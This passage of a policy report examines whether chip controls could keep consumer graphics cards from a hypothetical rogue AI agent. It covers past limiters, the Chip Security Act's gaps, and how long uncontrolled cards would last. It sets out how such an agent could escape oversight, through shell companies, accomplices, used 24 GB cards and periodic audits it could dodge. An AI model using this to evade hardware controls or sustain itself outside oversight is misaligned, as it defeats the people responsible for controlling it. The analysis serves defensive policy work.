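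Nvidia never put the limit on the RTX 3090, because the card's high price made it less attractive to miners. The 3090 was the only gaming card in that group with 24 GB of memory, which would now make it the most useful of them to a rogue agent.

Outsiders defeated Nvidia's mining limiter in stages. Harmer (2022) reported in *NVIDIA's RTX 30-Series Anti-Crypto Efforts Now Almost Totally Undermined* that all three versions had been partly or fully bypassed by 19 May 2022. PC Gamer's *Nvidia's GPU mining limiter has been fully unlocked* described a full bypass on the RTX 3080 Ti after about a year of work, with mixed results on other models.

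That October, a month after Ethereum stopped using mining, Nvidia itself apparently removed the limit. TechPowerUp's *NVIDIA Removes Hashrate Limiter for RTX 30-series LHR GPUs* (2022) reported that a new driver lifted it without any mention in the release notes, and suggested that Nvidia wanted to clear unsold stock. A company that adopts a control for commercial reasons may remove it when those reasons no longer apply.

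Nvidia could have put the limit in the next driver for all older cards, and some owners would have installed it. But customers had paid for full performance, and Smith thought the law probably required the labels on the new cards. Miners could also have avoided the limit by keeping their old drivers.

Nvidia also had an easier job than a regulator looking for rogue agents would have. Ethereum mining makes a distinctive pattern of random memory reads, which Smith considered easy to tell apart from games and even from other computing work. A rogue agent running Qwen3.8-27B, however, makes the same kind of calculations as a hobbyist using the model to write code, so a limit that slowed the agent would also slow the hobbyist.

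### The Galaxy Note 7

Samsung had more success with phones. In 2016 it recalled the Galaxy Note 7 because the battery could catch fire. On 9 December, after owners had returned more than 93% of the recalled phones in the United States, Samsung announced an update that would stop the rest from charging or working as mobile devices.

Samsung relied on the mobile carriers to deliver the update. Verizon, the largest in the country, at first refused because the update could put people with no other phone at risk, Fortune (2016) reported. It agreed within a week. Popular Science listed the carriers' dates as 27 December for T-Mobile, 5 January for AT&T and Verizon, and 8 January for Sprint.

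Customers still had to install the update. Fortune (2016) reported that T-Mobile's update would stop the phone from charging and connecting once they did. Rash (2016), in *Samsung Galaxy Note7 Software Update to Disable Charging Entirely*, pointed out that some owners might refuse the update and that a phone could still run while plugged in. Carriers could also refuse to serve a phone, whatever software it had. By late December, Note 7s had lost network access in New Zealand, Australia and Canada, according to Deidre R. (2016), in *T-Mobile rolls out final Galaxy Note 7 update*.

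Samsung had several advantages that a maker of graphics cards lacks.

| What helped Samsung | Galaxy Note 7 | Used gaming card |
|---|---|---|
| A way to deliver the update | Carriers sent it to each phone | The owner downloads it or does without |
| A service that others can cut off | The mobile network | None, since the card needs only electricity |
| A reason for the owner to agree | Risk of fire, and a refund or exchange | None, unless somebody pays |
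| A record of the remaining units | Carriers could identify phones on their networks | No complete register |

The recall and refunds had brought back most of the phones before Samsung sent the final update, which was meant to remotely disable the phones of the last 7% of owners. These owners were reluctant to give up a phone they liked, but few would have had the skill or motive to defeat the update. A rogue agent has a strong motive to defeat an update that disables its cards, because its survival depends on them.

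### The data-centre clause in the GeForce licence

Nvidia also limits the use of gaming cards by contract. Under the February 2025 version of its driver licence, GeForce software "is not licensed for datacenter deployment". The clause applies to cards already sold as well as new ones, because both need a driver. A separate GeForce licence has the same ban but exempts blockchain processing, the kind of work that Nvidia later tried to slow on some cards.

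Anyone who breaks the terms automatically loses the licence and must destroy all copies of the software, but the driver keeps working. Nvidia would have to find out about the breach and then take legal action, in most cases through arbitration in California.

This is a real threat to a cloud company, which has a known address and needs to keep buying from Nvidia, but a much weaker one to a rogue agent operating through a shell company.

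The clause might not apply to a small operation. The licence doesn't define "data centre", and it doesn't forbid running AI models on a gaming card. An industrial unit with 500 machines could reasonably count as a data centre, but a house with four probably would not. An agent that spread its machines over many houses to avoid detection might therefore also comply with the clause.

### How much a retrofit could achieve

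Nobody can add new circuits to a card after sale, or force a change on a card whose holder refuses it. Adding a protected key is probably also impossible, except perhaps on the RTX 5090. But a maker could probably add a licence check through a firmware update if the owner agreed, and if the card could not be returned to older firmware, the check would remain after the owner sold the card.

This last possibility matters because a rogue agent would buy many of its cards from ordinary owners. If enough owners accepted the new firmware, fewer uncontrolled cards would reach the used market. The table starts from the middle estimate of 5 million cards with 24 GB or more, and assumes that a tenth of them are resold each year and that nobody breaks the check.

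| Owners who accept the check | Uncontrolled cards left | Uncontrolled cards resold each year | Share needed for 1,000 copies | Share needed for 100,000 copies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 5 million | 500,000 | 0.4% | 40% |
| 50% | 2.5 million | 250,000 | 0.8% | 80% |
| 93% | 350,000 | 35,000 | 6% | Nearly six years' supply |

If owners returned 93% of their cards, the rate at which Americans returned their Note 7 phones, an operation with 100,000 copies would need more than half of the uncontrolled cards left in the world. An operation with 1,000 copies could still find the 2,000 cards it needs within a year, and one with a few copies would need only a handful of cards.

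A rate near 93% is unlikely. Samsung offered refunds for a phone that might catch fire, whereas card owners would get nothing for accepting a restriction. Cards without the check would probably also sell for more, which would give owners a reason to refuse it. The check would also have to survive outside attacks and the maker's own mistakes. Nvidia's mining limit was on cards built for it, and it still lasted less than three weeks before a faulty driver switched it off.

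## What the proposed rules for new chips cover

Owners can refuse changes to cards they already have, so most proposals put the controls in place before a chip reaches its user. The proposal closest to becoming US law is the Chip Security Act, a bill against chip smuggling. Senator Tom Cotton introduced it in May 2025, and House members from both parties, including Bill Huizenga and Bill Foster, introduced a matching bill. In June 2026, Huizenga offered a revised version, *Amendment to Rules Comm. Print 119–33* (Huizenga, 2026), as an addition to the National Defense Authorization Act, the annual defence bill.

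The Act was not yet law in early December 2026, but its chances looked good. On 3 December Tim Scott, who chairs the Senate Banking Committee, backed a group of chip bills for the first time, according to a Politico report quoted in Political Wire's *Tim Scott Endorses Chip Measures for Defense Bill* (2026). Faisal (2026) writes in *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China* that Scott was the last lawmaker whose approval the bills needed. House and Senate leaders had already agreed to put the Act and two of the other bills into the defence bill, which Congress has passed every year for more than half a century. Those two would restrict sales of Nvidia's Blackwell-class chips and of chipmaking equipment to China. Negotiators had not released the final text by 4 December, and it may differ from the June amendment.

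### What exporters would have to do

The amendment gives the Commerce Department a year to require a "chip security mechanism" on advanced AI chips that go abroad. The mechanism must show whether somebody has illegally moved a chip to a country under a US arms embargo, such as China, or to any other country the department names.

The requirement also applies when a chip moves between two foreign countries or gets a new user in the same foreign country. If a company in Malaysia sold its old H100s to another Malaysian company after the rule took effect, the chips would apparently need a mechanism at that point. So the Act could apply to some data-centre chips already in use.

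An exporter could comply in several ways, depending on what the department accepts:

- Auditors could visit the approved site periodically or take an inventory of the chips there.
- A US company, its subsidiary or another organisation that the department trusts could periodically confirm that it can account for every chip.
- The chips could answer timed signals from a landmark server.
- The department could approve any other method that gives strong evidence that nobody has diverted the chips.

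The amendment uses "attestation" to mean a company's own confirmation, not cryptographic proof from a chip. The department can also set different requirements for different regions and companies. It could accept audits everywhere, and then no chip would have to report anything.

Rehman (2026), in *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act*, objects that the audits only have to be "periodic". An owner who knew the date could move incriminating equipment off-site beforehand, which is why nuclear inspectors also make visits at short notice. Rehman claims no legal expertise, but the Act's wording supports the objection. The department could still require surprise visits.

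The amendment allows the department to keep a record of every exported chip, with its location and current user, but doesn't require it to. This may be the most useful power against a rogue agent, because investigators who had identified one shell company could look up which chips it held and who had supplied them.

### What the Act leaves out

The Act's strictest limit is its definition of a covered product. The product must fall under certain export-control classifications, and its maker must have designed or marketed it for data centres. The department must also keep revising the list so that it covers only data-centre products. Officials could therefore remove products that turned out to be for gamers, but they couldn't add gaming cards even if people started running dangerous AI on them.

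The Act also doesn't apply to chips inside the United States. Export law is poorly suited to regulating domestic sales, and the sponsors are concerned with chips that end up in China. But a rogue agent could use chips that never leave the country. For example, its accomplice could buy a server full of H100s in Texas and install it in Ohio.

Under other clauses, the department does not have to require a kill switch, a geofence (which stops a chip from working outside a permitted area) or anything else that may hinder what a chip can do. An operating licence would probably count as a hindrance too. The department also does not have to require location checks that need physical changes to the hardware. Of the main chip-level controls, that leaves only location verification, and audits can replace it.

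These clauses limit what the Act requires the department to do, but they don't expressly forbid it to do more. Another provision lets the department require "enhanced" mechanisms after further study, which must consider ways to prevent unauthorised use. A future Commerce Secretary might try to use that provision to impose a licence scheme, but a chipmaker would have a strong argument that Congress had not meant to allow one.

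### The timetable and the waiver

If the Act took effect on 31 December 2026, its deadlines would be as follows.

| Step | Time allowed | Latest date |
|---|---|---|
| Report to Congress on which mechanisms to use | 210 days | 29 July 2027 |
| Proposed regulations | 270 days | 27 September 2027 |
| Final rule, with the first mechanisms required | 1 year | 31 December 2027 |
| First study of stronger mechanisms | 2 years | 31 December 2028 |
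| Stronger mechanisms, if the department wants them | 2 years after the study | 31 December 2030 |

These dates are deadlines, so the department could move faster. The original bill set tighter deadlines, which Rehman compares with those in the version that the House Foreign Affairs Committee passed in March 2026. The June amendment loosened one provision further.

| Provision | May 2025 bill | March 2026 committee version | June 2026 amendment |
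|---|---|---|---|
| First mechanisms | Within 180 days | Within 1 year | Within 1 year |
| Duty to report suspected diversion | Within 180 days | Within 1 year | Within 1 year, if the department wants one |
| First study of stronger mechanisms | Within 1 year | Within 2 years | Within 2 years |
| Stronger mechanisms that the department finds appropriate | Mandatory | Optional | Optional |

The basic duty also weakened between March and June. The committee's version required mechanisms "to the maximum extent practicable". The amendment requires them only as far as they fit the department's own recommendations to Congress, so a reluctant department could limit the requirement by recommending very little.

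The department can also waive any of the Act's requirements because of foreign competition. Each year it must compare foreign chips with American ones. To grant a waiver, it must find that the mechanisms place an undue burden on US competitiveness and are inconsistent with national security. It must also find that its other export powers have failed to deal with a large supply of foreign chips without mechanisms. It must also give Congress 30 days' notice and a detailed quantitative analysis. These conditions are demanding, but a large enough supply of uncontrolled foreign chips could lead the department to waive the requirements for American ones.

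### The definition applied to a gaming card, a workstation card and an H100

US export rules already restrict some gaming cards. They rate a chip by its total processing performance, which is

total processing performance = trillions of operations a second × bits per number

using the chip's best result without shortcuts for skipping zeros. An RTX 5090 performs 838 trillion 8-bit operations a second, so it rates 838 × 8, or about 6,700. Since October 2023 the main limit has been 4,800, with lower limits for some data-centre chips. Gaming cards at or above 4,800 face restrictions on sale to China, and Nvidia responded by making slower versions for Chinese buyers, the RTX 4090 D and later the RTX 5090 D.

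The Chip Security Act starts from the same classifications and then removes everything that its maker didn't design or market for data centres.

| Product | Memory | Approximate rating | At or above 4,800? | Would the June amendment cover it? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RTX 3090 | 24 GB | 2,300 | No | No |
| RTX 4090 | 24 GB | 5,300 | Yes | No |
| RTX 5090 | 32 GB | 6,700 | Yes | No |
| RTX PRO 6000 Workstation Edition | 96 GB | 8,000 | Yes | Probably not |
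| RTX PRO 6000 Server Edition | 96 GB | 8,000 | Yes | Yes, outside the US |
| H100 | 80 GB | 15,800 | Yes | Yes, outside the US |

The RTX 5090 is the clearest exemption. Nvidia sells it to gamers, and the GeForce driver licence forbids data-centre use, which would be good evidence that the company never intended the card for data centres. The exemption does not depend on how the buyer uses the card, so the Act would not require an audit even if somebody put 10,000 of them in a warehouse abroad to run AI models.

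This is a weakness even against smugglers, because a Chinese company that can't get H100s could buy smuggled gaming cards instead. The existing restrictions on selling the fastest cards to China would still apply, but there would be no new way to locate the cards after they were sold.

The original bill appears to have had no data-centre test. It listed products by export classification alone, so it would probably have covered any exported RTX 5090. Even that version would not have covered the RTX 3090, which is too slow to reach the limit but has the same 24 GB of memory as an RTX 4090.

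The RTX PRO 6000 is a harder case because its two editions have the same chip design and amount of memory. A lawyer could argue that Nvidia markets the chip for data centres and that every card containing it should count. On that reading, the RTX 5090 might also count because it uses the same design. But the exemption extends to finished products that contain a covered chip, so officials would probably judge each card separately and, of the two editions, require a mechanism only in the Server Edition.

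That distinction leaves out the Workstation Edition, a very useful card. Three of them together have 288 GB of memory, enough for the 276 GB of weights in DeepSeek V4.1 Flash at 4 bits. Holding those weights on gaming cards would take 12. The test also depends heavily on how a maker describes its products. To avoid the rule, a company could sell more of its chips on boards with fans and advertise them for desktops.

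The Act covers exported H100s, but only to check whether they have gone to a forbidden country. A rogue agent's shell company in Malaysia could buy H100s legally, keep them where it said it would and pass every audit. An inspector might notice something odd about the business, but inspections aren't meant to find rogue agents.

### The case for tracking chips

The Act is much better designed for the problem its sponsors want to solve, which is smuggling. Erich Grunewald of IAPS told Transformer that smugglers usually use a shell company or distributor, which legally imports chips into a third country such as Malaysia, relabels them, ships them to China and disappears. A shipment can be a handful of GPUs or as many as 10,000. Regular location checks would show that the chips had moved, or at least that they had stopped responding, while investigators still had a recent trail to follow.

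The evidence of smuggling is strong. Transformer cites a Financial Times investigation that found $1 billion of Nvidia chips had reached China secretly in three months, and a New York Times report of traders openly selling H100s in a Shenzhen market. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, said in 2025 that there was no evidence of any diversion, but at a Senate hearing on 3 December 2026 he told Scott, "I do believe that computers are being smuggled with our chips in it" (Mollman, 2026, *Jensen Huang meets Senate scrutiny over AI and national security*).

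Scott opened that hearing by listing ways around the controls, including smuggling, middlemen in third countries and remote access to chips abroad (Hendrix, *Transcript of Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's Testimony Before the Senate Banking Committee*, 2026). All of these concern China's access to data-centre chips. Senator Elizabeth Warren, who supports the three bills, described a broader aim. Faisal reports her saying that "any chip that leaves the United States should be tagged". Taken literally, that would include every gaming card that a US seller ships abroad, but the amendment would not require such tagging.

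### Whether the industry could comply

The Semiconductor Industry Association, which represents US chip companies including Nvidia, has opposed the bill since its first months. In July 2025 it joined other trade groups in calling the tracking requirements "burdensome" and asking for a full technical review before any legislation. In March 2026 it called the requirements new and untested, according to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026). The June amendment partly meets the request for a review by requiring the department to consult industry and report on feasibility and cost before it writes the rule.

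The objection is partly valid against the original deadline, because major changes to a chip's design usually take two to three years and the May 2025 bill allowed only 180 days. But James Petrie, who designed the security blocks for disabling chips, told Transformer that Nvidia's documents show the necessary key is already inside its processors. If so, data-centre chips like the H100 need only new firmware, which could take as little as six months by one IAPS estimate.

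Foster's account also weakens the objection. He recalled in a November 2026 interview that Nvidia's representatives had responded to the technical questions with "yeah, of course we can do this". They never put it in writing, and Nvidia didn't respond when MIT Technology Review asked about it. One congressman's memory of a private conversation would be weak evidence by itself, but Nvidia has since started requiring a similar system from some of its customers.

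That system is Fleet Intelligence, which Nvidia announced in December 2025 as an optional tool for customers who wanted to monitor their chips across several data centres. On 30 November 2026, three days before the hearing, Nvidia said it would require neoclouds outside the United States to use the tool (Martin, 2026, *Nvidia To Use Fleet Intelligence Tool To Combat GPU Smuggling*). Neoclouds are newer cloud companies that mostly rent out AI chips.

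Fleet Intelligence estimates a chip's location from server data and signal delays, and it covers more than 100,000 data-centre GPUs, according to EconoTimes' *Nvidia Requires Emerging Overseas Cloud Providers to Track GPU Locations* (2026). If the total is close to 100,000, that is less than 3% of the data-centre accelerators shipped in the third quarter of 2026 alone. Nvidia gave no starting date for the new requirement. Voltgrid News' *NVIDIA Location Verification for Non-US Neoclouds; Tool Covers 100K GPUs* (2026) cites an estimate from CSET, a Georgetown University research centre, that the location is accurate to about 20 miles at best. That is accurate enough to show whether a chip is in Malaysia or China.

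In his written testimony, *Statement of Jensen Huang* (2026), Huang presented the tool as a way to detect and prevent smuggling, but added that no company could stop smuggling alone. Nvidia still opposes kill switches and hidden backdoors, arguing that attackers could find and use them. This is a serious argument, because a switch that could turn off every new Nvidia chip would be a very valuable target for a hostile government. The argument is much weaker against location checks.

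All of this evidence about feasibility concerns data-centre chips. The association's case would be much stronger if Congress applied the same requirement to gaming cards, because they would probably need new hardware, and the two to three years a redesign takes would then be a real obstacle.

### China's suspicions and foreign chipmakers

In 2025 Chinese officials questioned the security of Nvidia's processors, apparently because of the tracking bill, and Nvidia responded by publicly denying that its chips had kill switches. In July 2026 the Chinese government denounced the plan to put the three export measures into the defence bill and called US curbs a threat to global supply chains (Chow, 2026, *Beijing denounces US chip curbs as threat to global supply chains*).

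Nvidia's main worry, according to Transformer, is that customers abroad will stop trusting its products. Some might turn to Huawei, the Chinese maker of the best-known alternative to Nvidia's AI chips, though Huawei's chips were still far behind in quality and quantity in 2025. The waiver in the amendment is a response to this concern.

Gaming cards are easier to regulate in one respect, because three American companies, Nvidia, AMD and Intel, design nearly all of them. If Congress required a control in every new card these companies designed, the requirement would at first cover almost the whole market, including cards sold abroad.

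Other makers would then have a reason to sell cards without the control. Moore Threads, a Beijing company, already makes gaming cards. Huawei sells a 96 GB AI card for servers, the Atlas 300I Duo, whose memory is less than half as fast as an RTX 4090's. Chinese cards have generally been slower than Nvidia's and harder to use with common AI software. Gamers would notice these drawbacks immediately, but an agent that programs well could adapt its model and accept the lower speed. For a large model, memory per dollar would matter more than speed.

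The United States could ban imports of uncontrolled cards, which would make them harder to buy there but not in most of the world. It could also put pressure on foreign factories that depend on American equipment, as it already does for advanced AI chips, but this would be less effective against a company with its own supply chain in China. The June amendment cannot put mechanisms on chips that a Chinese company designs, makes and sells at home, and its waiver responds to such chips by loosening the rules for American ones. Only the governments of the countries where those companies operate could close this gap, probably through an international agreement.

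### What a rule for gaming cards would need

To cover the cards that a rogue agent would want, Congress would first have to replace the data-centre test with a measure of what a card can run. Speed alone would be a poor measure. Intel's Arc Pro B60, a 2025 workstation card, has 24 GB of memory but a speed rating of only about 1,600, a third of the export limit. A memory threshold of 24 GB would cover both it and the successors of the RTX 3090. The rule would also have to cover desktops with shared memory, or buyers could switch to those.

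The rule would have to apply to sales inside the United States, so it would be product regulation instead of export control. One precedent is the federal limits on radio interference that electronic devices, including graphics cards, must meet before shops can sell them. But those limits concern the device itself, and owners don't need permission to keep using it.

A rule against rogue agents would have to require an operating licence for each card, or a similar control on its use, because location checks would achieve little. Someone would have to decide who could hold a licence and what happened to it when the owner sold the card.

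The number of new cards is a smaller obstacle than it seems. If 3.3% of the 44.8 million add-in boards shipped in 2025 had 24 GB of memory or more, the same share as in the middle estimate for cards in use, the rule would apply to about 1.5 million cards a year. The true share is probably higher, because newer cards tend to have more memory, but data-centre accelerators now ship at a rate of about 15 million a year.

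The owners are a much bigger problem. Companies buy accelerators by the thousand and have lawyers to handle the paperwork, whereas most gaming cards go to individuals who own only one. Checking whether a million private buyers were honest about their plans would be expensive and intrusive, and would probably miss a careful accomplice. The Bureau of Industry and Security, the part of the Commerce Department that enforces export controls, already has too few people to stop ordinary smuggling.

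The sponsors have little reason to extend the rules to gaming cards. Their concern is China, where a shipment of 10,000 accelerators matters far more than a few gaming cards. They also needed more than a year and a half and several concessions to get a narrower bill this far against the industry's resistance. A rule for gaming cards would add millions of annoyed customers to the opposition. And no one has yet identified a serious crime by a rogue agent running on such cards.

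Foster told MIT Technology Review that he would introduce a stricter bill in the new year, requiring licences to operate advanced GPUs and a licence check before a chip could connect. The bill could cover some gaming cards, depending on how he defines "advanced". If he used the current export limit without the data-centre test, it would cover the RTX 5090 but not the Arc Pro B60.

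## How long uncontrolled cards would last if every new one were controlled

The case for controls on new chips is strongest if we assume that the proposed rules have no gaps, and that from a certain date every new graphics card in the world, including those from Chinese makers, has a control that nobody can remove. A rogue agent could then get uncontrolled cards only from the stock that people already own. That stock would shrink every year, so the rule would eventually close the purchased-hardware route. The protection it gave would depend on how long that took and what the old cards could do in the meantime.

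### How fast the stock would shrink

The simplest model assumes that the same fraction of the remaining cards drops out each year:

stock left after t years = starting stock × e<sup>−t ÷ average life</sup>

The starting stock is the number of uncontrolled cards on the day the rule takes effect, and t is the number of years since then. Average life is the mean number of years before a card leaves the stock. The constant e, about 2.718, appears because the model assumes that the same fraction of the remaining cards leaves each year. That fraction is 22% if the average life is four years and 12% if it is eight. The model doesn't account for age, so it treats a six-year-old card as no more likely to leave the stock next year than a new one.

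Judging by sales, add-in boards stay in use for roughly four years. The eight-year figure allows for cards that still work after their owners have stopped using them. For a starting stock of 150 million boards, the model gives these results.

| Average life | Left after 5 years | Left after 10 years | Left after 20 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 years | 43 million | 12 million | 1 million |
| 8 years | 80 million | 43 million | 12 million |

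Most of these cards have too little memory to run a capable model, so the next table covers only those with 24 GB or more. It starts from either 5 million cards, the middle estimate, or 8 million, the estimate based on Steam's July 2026 figures.

| Starting stock | Average life | Left after 5 years | Left after 10 years | Left after 20 years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 million | 4 years | 1.4 million | 410,000 | 34,000 |
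| 5 million | 8 years | 2.7 million | 1.4 million | 410,000 |
| 8 million | 4 years | 2.3 million | 660,000 | 54,000 |
| 8 million | 8 years | 4.3 million | 2.3 million | 660,000 |

A thousand copies of a small model need 2,000 cards, and even the lowest number in the table is 17 times that. A stock of 5 million would take 31 years to fall to 2,000 if cards last four years on average, and 63 years if they last eight. Starting from 8 million adds only two to four years, so uncertainty about average life matters much more than uncertainty about the starting stock.

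An agent would struggle to buy 2,000 cards even before then, because most owners aren't selling. If a tenth of the remaining cards are sold each year, 2,000 cards would be a tenth of annual sales once the stock fell to 200,000. A stock of 5 million would take about 13 years to fall that far with a four-year card life, and 26 years with an eight-year life.

The rule would restrict a large operation much sooner. A hundred thousand copies need 200,000 cards, which is 40% of a year's resales under the middle estimate. Annual resales would fall below 200,000 within about four years if cards have the shorter life, or seven if they have the longer one. The agent could still accumulate cards over several years, but it would be competing for a shrinking supply. A perfect rule on new cards could therefore limit a rogue agent's growth within a decade, but a small operation would have plenty of hardware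 for much longer.

### Wear and delay

Electronic parts wear out, so an old card is probably more likely to fail than a new one. The wear-out curve below accounts for this by assuming that a card's risk of dropping out of the stock rises in proportion to its age. It starts from 5 million cards and assumes that steady sales before the rule left a mix of new and old ones.

| Risk of dropping out | Average life | Left after 5 years | Left after 10 years | Left after 20 years |
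|---|---|---|---|---|
| The same every year | 4 years | 1.4 million | 410,000 | 34,000 |
| Rises with age | 4 years | 590,000 | 8,600 | None |
| The same every year | 8 years | 2.7 million | 1.4 million | 410,000 |
| Rises with age | 8 years | 2.2 million | 590,000 | 8,600 |

The two curves differ most in the tail. With a four-year life and a rising risk, 8,600 cards remain after ten years, so an agent that wanted 2,000 would have to find and buy nearly a quarter of all those left in the world. The stock would fall to 200,000 after about 7 years, or 13 with an eight-year life. Both times are half as long as in the simpler model.

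The wear-out curve may underestimate how long the cards would last. Cards with 24 GB were rare before 2020, so the present stock is younger than it would be if sales had been steady. Use also varies widely, from cards that run hot all day to cards that sit in a careful owner's second computer. Suppose a tenth of the 5 million cards have an average life of 16 years and the rest have four, with a constant risk of failure in both groups. After 20 years about 174,000 cards would remain, five times as many as if they all had an average life of four years, and most would come from the long-lived tenth. The number left after 20 years therefore depends mainly on how long the most durable cards last, which is hard to infer from an average for all cards.

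Each year of delay adds another year's sales to the stock of uncontrolled cards, or about 1.5 million high-memory cards at the 2025 sales rate and 1.1 million at the rate Peddie forecasts for 2028. If sales only replace losses, a year's delay means the stock starts to decline a year later. At any date after that, there would be 28% more uncontrolled cards if cards last four years on average, or 13% more if they last eight, assuming a constant risk of loss.

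Controls would probably take several years to reach new gaming cards. A law would have to come first, and redesigning a chip takes two to three years, so the end of 2030 would be an early start. At sales of 1.5 million high-memory cards a year, the stock would grow by then from 5 million to 5.6 million if each card lasted four years, or to 7.8 million if each lasted eight. It would grow faster if more new cards had 24 GB. Makers have been adding memory with each generation, but Peddie (2026), in *Graphics board shipments fall as costs rise*, warns that shortages and higher prices could interrupt that trend.

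### How long graphics cards keep working

A gamer usually retires a card because new games run badly on it, not because it has stopped working. The four-year figure comes from sales and the number of boards in use, so it measures when cards are retired. A retired card may be sold second-hand or kept in a drawer, and if it has 24 GB of memory, it is the kind of card a rogue agent would want.

Controlling every new card could make uncontrolled ones easier to buy at first. If the cards have a four-year life, owners would stop using about 1.1 million of the 5 million high-memory cards in the first year. If half of those still worked and went up for sale, they would roughly double the number sold in a normal year, which is about 500,000.

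The largest public set of failure data comes from Titan, a supercomputer at Oak Ridge National Laboratory in Tennessee, which ran 18,688 GPUs from 2012 to 2019. *GATE* (2025), an economic model of AI automation, estimates from these data that the average time to failure is 2.8 years, and so assumes that computing hardware wears out at a rate of 0.3 a year. At that rate, 22% of cards would last five years.

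The failure counts suggest a much longer life than the 2.8-year average. In *A Spatially Correlated Competing Risks Time-to-Event Model for Supercomputer GPU Failure Data*, Min, Hong and colleagues (2023) analysed 19,319 Titan GPUs installed before 2016 and counted 4,220 failures, so 78% of the cards had no recorded failure. If the cards spent five years in service on average, about 4% failed each year. The true rate was probably higher, because more than 30,000 GPUs passed through Titan's 18,688 positions, and the operators must have removed many cards that had not yet failed. The 2.8-year average may describe only the cards that failed.

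Titan's failures also had an unusual cause. Oak Ridge National Laboratory traced those that began in 2016 to corrosion in a single resistor on the board. Cards that ran hotter or did more work failed more often. Many failures came after about three and a half years of service, which fits a wear-out curve, but few of the cards installed from 2016 onwards failed. The operators could also repair the machine, and *GPU Lifetimes on Titan Supercomputer* (Ostrouchov, Maxwell and colleagues, 2020) describes three rounds of rework.

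Former mining cards are a closer match, because they are gaming cards that have run day and night, as a rogue agent's would. Tom's Hardware's *Buying Second-Hand GPUs Is a Good Idea, Even From Miners* describes how the YouTube channel LinusTechTips tested 19 used cards, probably from miners. Seventeen performed about as well as lightly used cards of the same models. Of the other two, an RTX 3060 overheated and failed a memory test, and an RX 5700 XT ran slightly slowly in a stress test but normally in games. With only one serious failure in 19 cards, the true failure rate could be anywhere from under 1% to about 26%. Sellers had also presumably thrown out most of the dead cards already.

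The card maker Palit has claimed that constant mining costs a card about 10% of its performance a year. Palit has an interest in selling new cards and gave no details. Even if the claim is right, a card would keep nearly half its speed after seven years, which is enough for an agent that can tolerate running slowly.

Memory damage would be more serious. According to PC Gamer's *Look out, used mining GPUs are turning up with dead memory chips*, mining puts little stress on the processor but can burn out the memory chips around it, and a miner may bypass dead chips before selling the card. A gamer might not notice a few missing gigabytes, but a 24 GB card that had lost a third of its memory could no longer hold Microsoft's 18 GB version of Qwen3.8-27B.

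New cards rarely fail. Tom's Hardware reports a 0.25% failure rate in 2025 for Nvidia's own-brand cards at Puget Systems, a workstation builder that stresses that its records cover only its own machines. The effect of age is hard to separate from that of design. In an earlier report, Puget found that motherboards failed at a steadily higher rate the older they were, but that a jump in failures among Intel processors about three years old came mainly from one less reliable product line.

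Surveys of cards in use show that many last well beyond four years. The GTX 1060, from 2016, was still in 1.95% of the machines in Steam's October 2025 survey, according to Insider Gaming, and the GTX 1650, from April 2019, was the fifth most common GPU. Club386's *Over a fifth of PC gamers use GPUs with no ray tracing* added up the models in the same survey that lack Nvidia's newer graphics and AI circuits or their equivalents. Some of these cards are newer than their designs, and they have too little memory to be useful to a rogue agent. But there is no obvious reason for cards with more memory to fail much sooner.

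Based on this evidence, eight years is a better guess than four for how long a card can work. There is little evidence here about what happens after ten years. The RTX 3090 came out in 2020, so even the oldest common 24 GB gaming cards have been in use for only about six years.

### Better models on the same card

While the stock shrinks, each remaining card becomes more useful, because developers keep releasing better models that fit in the same memory. Epoch AI's 6-to-12-month lag for one-card models doesn't isolate this effect, since the size limit rose when the RTX 5090 arrived. Epoch AI's published scores for individual models allow a comparison at a fixed size. Among models with up to 28 billion parameters, which fit on a 24 GB card, the best score on the science test GPQA-Diamond rose from 36% in June 2024 to 69% in April 2025. The best score among models of any size rose from 54%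 to 84% over the same period, so the gap on that test narrowed slightly, from 18 percentage points to 15.

Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, used results from 38 benchmarks to place 179 models on a single scale of capability, then compared each model's score with the computing power used to train it. Their central estimate is that better algorithms reduce the computing power needed to train a model to a given capability about sixfold a year. The estimate is very uncertain, as results from three families of Llama models put the annual improvement anywhere from nothing to 50-fold.

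The sixfold figure concerns the cost of training a model, whereas an old card limits the size and speed of the model it runs, so the figure can't be applied directly to the card. A developer can spend far more on training its next 27-billion-parameter model than it spent on the last one, and the owner of an old card benefits at no extra cost. One-card models could therefore improve faster than better algorithms alone would allow, until they reach a limit set by their size.

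Algorithmic gains may also be smaller for models trained with less computing power. An earlier estimate put the total gain in training efficiency from 2012 to 2023 at 22,000-fold, or about 2.5-fold a year. In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) removed recent improvements from small models to measure how much each had contributed. Even after adding estimates from other research, they could explain less than a 100-fold gain at small scales, or about 1.5-fold a year. Most of the gain they could explain at large scales came from two changes that help more as the scale of training grows: the move to the transformer, the design behind today's language models, and a better balance between model size and training data. Ho and colleagues did not have enough data to test whether gains depend on scale.

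This calls for caution about the sixfold figure, but it doesn't imply that one-card models will stop improving. The largest transformer that Gundlach and colleagues trained had 29 million parameters, so a modern one-card model such as Qwen3.8-27B, with about a thousand times as many, is large by their standards.

Memory sets a firmer limit on how many facts a model can store. *Densing Law of LLMs* (2024) found that the number of parameters needed for a given level of performance halved about every 3.3 months. If that continued, a 27-billion-parameter model would match one about 12 times its size from a year earlier. But *Incompressible Knowledge Probes* (Li, 2026) tested 100 open-weight models on obscure facts that they can't work out by reasoning, such as the founding years of little-known institutions, and found that newer models did no better than older ones of the same size. Earlier research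 that Li cites suggests models can store 2 to 4 bits per parameter, so a 27-billion-parameter model could hold roughly 7 to 14 GB of facts, however well its developer trains it.

An agent with an internet connection can look up most facts, so this limit is less serious than it seems. It would matter more if the agent had to recognise an unusual piece of software without knowing what to search for.

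Old cards are also slow, and newer models tend to need more output for each answer. Epoch AI found that average response length was growing fivefold a year for models that reason before answering and 2.2-fold for others. Qwen3.8-27B already needs about 24 minutes per benchmark task on an RTX 4090, and two more years of fivefold growth would raise that to about ten hours. Growth that fast may not last, but part of each year's improvement in models comes from extra calculation, and an old card can't do more calculations per second than when it was new.

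### Absolute ability and ability relative to defenders

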